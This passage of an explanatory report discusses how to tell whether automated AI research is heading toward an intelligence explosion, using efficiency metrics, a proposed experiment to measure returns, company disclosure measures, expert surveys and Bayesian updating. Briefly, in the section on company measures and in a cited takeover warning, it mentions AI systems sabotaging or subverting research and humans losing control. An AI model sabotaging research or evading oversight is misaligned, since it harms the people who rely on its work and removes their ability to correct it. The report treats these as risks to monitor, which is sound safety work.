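| Efficiency gains at fixed compute | Each doubling takes less time than the last | Doublings take about the same time | Doublings take longer and longer | Companies; outsiders can make rough estimates | Early |
| Research done without human direction | AI chooses what to study, and progress speeds up | AI does more of the work, but people still choose the direction | AI's share stops rising | Only companies | Early, if companies report it |
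| Adding researchers while compute for experiments stays constant | Much faster progress | Somewhat faster progress | Hardly any difference | Only companies, if they run the experiment | Early |
| Success on tasks without automatic checks | Catches up with success on checked tasks | Rises but stays behind | Stalls | The public, for released models | Fairly early |
| Economic growth | Eventually far above past rates | Rises slowly | Gets a boost that fades once AI has spread | The public | Too late |

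Efficiency matters most for a software explosion, and Tadepalli found that it accounts for more of the uncertainty than any other input. If AI did all the research and the first doubling took 4.5 months, four doublings would take 18 months if r were 1 and about 15 months if it were 1.2. If r were 0.7, they would take 25 to 30 months, depending on how much the researchers duplicated one another's work. Fading progress would therefore be much easier to recognise than a weak explosion. Outsiders could easily miss both at the moment, because many companies stopped publishing the compute behind their models in 2024 and estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency vary widely. Those listed by Cunningham and colleagues range from 1.5-fold, for pre-training small models, to tenfold, for all stages of development.

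The figures on human direction are more striking but harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. People still chose the goals. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues from the think tank RAND, found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. An undisclosed system might, so only companies can be sure.

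Faster economic growth would come far too late to warn anyone. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. According to METR's November assessment, Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled during part of that period. Most of Nordhaus's tests would come too late for the same reason.

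### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues suggest tracking how much more productive AI research becomes with each point AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

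The 15% threshold assumes that efficiency and research effort have each grown threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. For other values, the threshold is roughly 15% divided by r. Ho and Whitfill's two estimates of r for language models lead to opposite results on this test. At 0.96, the threshold would be about 16% and the loop would be well short of sustaining itself, while at 1.89 the threshold would be about 8% and the loop would already be strong enough.

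Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency gains have not sped up to match, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

Two of the paper's co-authors added in a note for METR (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They called their calibration a very loose first draft.

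### An experiment to measure r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have already got most of what they can from theory and messy historical data. They would rather see experiments that give researchers different compute budgets at random, test whether methods found in small training runs also work in large ones, and measure how much software progress comes from better data. None of these would measure r by itself, but a company could build on them like this:

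1. It sets a task with a clear score, such as reducing the compute needed to train a small model to a given standard.
2. It starts many teams from its best current software and gives every team the same chips for experiments.
3. It chooses at random whether each team has 10 researchers or 20. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI agents would be cheaper than people for this kind of trial.
4. It records how long each team takes to double the software's efficiency once, and then again.

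Suppose, with invented numbers, that teams of 10 need 10 days for the first doubling and 15 for the second. In the growth equation, each doubling takes a team of fixed size 2^β times as long as the one before, so 2^β is 1.5 and β is about 0.58. If teams of 20 finish the first doubling in 6 days, twice as many researchers work 10/6 times as fast, so 2^λ is about 1.67 and λ is about 0.74. Dividing λ by β gives an r of about 1.26.

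If the larger teams took seven days instead of six, r would be about 0.88, and research would slow down instead of accelerating. Because a one-day difference changes the result, the company would need many teams to average out luck.

Because all the teams have the same chips, this λ measures what extra researchers can achieve when compute doesn't grow, as in a software explosion. The company could also give some teams twice the chips instead of twice the researchers. If the extra chips helped far more, a million AI researchers would probably spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

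The trial's biggest weakness is that it uses small models. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago describes research whose main finding suggests that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. A trial on small models could therefore make r look too high. To check this, the company would have to retrain larger models with the winning methods, and Ho and Whitfill accept that very few organisations could afford to do this at the frontier.

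A reader of their EA Forum post doubted that such experiments were feasible and preferred to study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for huge amounts of data or its difficulty learning on the job. That would also be useful, especially for predicting which tasks people will still do, but it wouldn't show how quickly research gets harder once AI can do all of it.

The easiest substitute is a survey, which companies could run right away. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would still be guesses, and in METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers could not tell whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down.

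### What companies could measure and report

Most of the useful evidence is inside a few companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies could track. Ten concern how much research AI does or how fast AI is improving. The table includes the paper's ratings of how feasible each one is and how sensitive the results would be.

| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
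|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on tests of AI research | High | Low |
| Trials comparing people, AI, and people working with AI | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys about AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as starting a training run | Low to moderate | High |
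| How researchers divide their time, recorded by software | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Number of researchers and the spread in their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| How compute is divided among training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| List of actions AI may take with and without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

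The other four concern human oversight. Companies would test whether their safeguards catch an AI system instructed to sabotage research, and measure how often models misbehave in evaluations. They would also record faults in AI-produced work and any real attempts by AI to subvert research. These measures would help show whether people could control an explosion, but not whether one was coming.

Chan and colleagues recommend using the measures together because each can mislead. Compute's share of spending could rise because AI was replacing researchers, or because chips had become more expensive. If the share of compute running internal agents also rose faster than the share serving customers, replacement would be the better explanation. The number of researchers is especially misleading. Until AI can do everything, people may become more valuable for the tasks that remain, so a company close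 to full automation might still be hiring.

Many of the measures would also give warning late, because they record automation that has already happened. The last steps of automation could be the hardest to notice. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly, and the share that people must do falls from 5% to 1%. AI's share would rise only from 95% to 99% on a chart, but research could become five times faster.

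In September, Chan and colleagues asked governments to consider making companies report such information to officials and independent auditors in a standard form. They want it to cover:

- the likelihood of an explosion, including how much compute, data, human-only tasks and long training runs hold research back, and how companies divide their spending among people, experiments and AI researchers
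- its onset, including the fraction of research contributions that come from AI and the rate at which algorithms are becoming more efficient
- oversight, including how companies decide to use AI more widely in their own research, who supervises it and what has gone wrong

Without the spending figures, nobody can properly calculate how fast research effort is growing, and so nobody can estimate r well. Cunningham and colleagues could find no data on what companies spend on running AI for research.

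Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover AI that companies use only for their own research or don't specify what to report. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research AI does, how much compute AI-directed experiments use, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. The March paper mentions the risk that companies will understate their automation to avoid regulation. They might also overstate it to impress investors. Independent checks would therefore be more useful than longer reports. The September paper suggests placing auditors or supervisors inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants.

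### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that someone considers an explosion and a plateau equally likely and ignores steady progress for simplicity. The odds are then 1 to 1. This person now learns that efficiency is doubling faster and faster at fixed compute, and judges that the chance of seeing this was 0.8 if an explosion is coming and 0.2 if a plateau is. The rule for updating is:

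new odds = old odds × (chance under explosion / chance under plateau)

The ratio is 4, so the new odds are 4 to 1 in favour of an explosion, a probability of 80%.

Now suppose that researchers at the same company report a large rise in their productivity, and that this observation, considered alone, also has chances of 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying by 4 again would give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. That would be correct only if, within each future, seeing one observation did not make the other more likely.

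Both observations could easily have the same cause. A new training method might have made the models much better at coding, which would speed up efficiency work and impress the staff even if a plateau were close. Once the first observation is known, the second is less surprising in either future. Its probability might be 0.9 under an explosion and 0.6 under a plateau, a ratio of only 1.5. The final odds would be 6 to 1 for an explosion, or 86%. If the two observations always occurred together, the second would leave the odds at 4 to 1.

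In the evidence from 2026, METR used Anthropic's capability index and staff surveys to reach its conclusion, so the index, the surveys and METR's assessment are not three independent signs of acceleration. A result from another company, or on tasks that computers cannot grade, would add more evidence than another coding benchmark.

### What experts expect

One way to choose the starting odds is to ask experts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. The interviewer described an intelligence explosion as AI developing ever better AI until the process no longer needed people, then asked whether participants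 expected this and whether they were sceptical of any part of it.

Twenty of the 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

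We can't infer from this sample what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 took part, ten of whom came through professional contacts or recommendations from other participants. People who already found the subject important were probably more likely to accept. The split between companies and universities is also hard to interpret. Company researchers see unreleased models, but some participants pointed out that believers are more likely to join these companies.

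The interviewer also asked participants what would change their minds. Several said an AI completing longer tasks, especially ones that take a person 40 hours. Others suggested an AI that could train a seven-billion-parameter model almost unaided, or invent a training method that still worked at 30 billion parameters. A professor chose an AI writing 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. Carlini's agents wrote a working 100,000-line compiler in 2026, though nobody has shown that every line is correct, and it did not set off an intelligence explosion. Inventing a training method that works at larger scale is a better milestone because it is part of the loop in which AI improves AI.

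Other well-known forecasts concern different events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a panel it had polled in April and May. The institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens by 2100. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. These forecasts would be later if they included the chance that it doesn't happen this century.

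In May, Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. His forecast and the panel's could both be right, although his sounds much bolder, because training a successor requires AI to do one kind of work from start to finish, whereas the panel's milestone covers law, accounting, teaching and everything else done mainly at a desk. An AI system that trained its successor would not necessarily cause an explosion either, because each successor might be only slightly better than the last.

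The most alarming forecast came from Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback. He said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He was talking about people losing control, which could happen without an intelligence explosion, and the article gives no number for "high".

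Together, these opinions are a good reason to avoid extreme starting odds, but they give little support for any exact figure. Someone who starts at 4 to 1 against an explosion and sees the observation in the example, which has a ratio of 4, should move to even odds. Someone who starts at 4 to 1 in favour should move to 16 to 1 in favour. Both starting points are reasonable on this evidence, so the answer still depends heavily on judgement.

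Expert opinion can also lead to double counting. Several of Field and colleagues' participants mentioned METR's time horizons, so anyone who adopts their odds and then updates on METR's original chart uses the same evidence twice. Only results that were published after the experts spoke should count as new.

### Slowdowns that prove nothing about the technology

A slowdown could also come from the law. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the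 next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

Such a wait would change the curves that researchers use to look for a plateau. A company that needed a three-month training run for each generation could complete only two generations a year, or slightly more, instead of four. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues also mention limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. If companies kept reaching such a limit, their scores would rise in a straight line that reflected only the law.

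To tell a legal slowdown from a technical one, auditors could look at what companies can do but are not allowed to do. At a technical limit, even small experiments would stop producing better algorithms. Under a rule that covered only large training runs, small experiments would continue to improve algorithms, and capability would probably jump when the rule ended. A stricter law might restrict the research itself, and then nobody could find out where the technical limit was.

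Companies could also make progress appear to plateau by keeping their best models to themselves. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. Scores on public benchmarks would then flatten while progress inside the companies sped up.

Money is another possible cause. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, and an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Construction hadn't yet collapsed. By late October, five of the largest technology companies had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, mostly on data centres and the equipment and energy for them.

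If investors stopped paying for larger training runs, AI progress could slow sharply without reaching a technical limit. By the earlier calculation, Anthropic's capability index would rise less than half as fast, even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. Efficiency at fixed compute would distinguish the two causes, because it would keep improving after a fall in spending but not at a technical limit. This test would become less clear after a year or two, since less money would also mean fewer experiments.

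### Jumps that fade

Revenue can also drive growth that looks like an intelligence explosion but isn't one. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a better model brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to train a better model. This feedback is real, but it depends on investors, factories and power stations, so it can't continue as fast as feedback that depends only on software.

A single large model can cause a similar mistake. If Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview mainly by using more compute, its jump in capability is weak evidence of how strong the loop is. Anthropic could check by training a model of the old size with the new methods. Any improvement over the old model would come from software, and the rest of the jump would come from scale. Even a large software gain would be evidence of a self-sustaining loop only if later gains came faster without more people or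 chips.

The hardest case to recognise is what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", in which AI speeds up its own development for a while. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times cheaper reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million, and making it 100 times cheaper reduces the total only to $50.5 million. Overall efficiency can never more than double, because the other part still costs $50 million however good AI becomes.

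A temporary spurt would show nearly all the signs of an explosion, including faster progress, excited staff and a rising share of AI-written research. Companies could tell the two apart by separately tracking how much AI improves each part of model training. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, and less in designing new model architectures, which take many resources to test. If architecture gains also sped up while compute stayed fixed, a temporary spurt would be a much less likely explanation.
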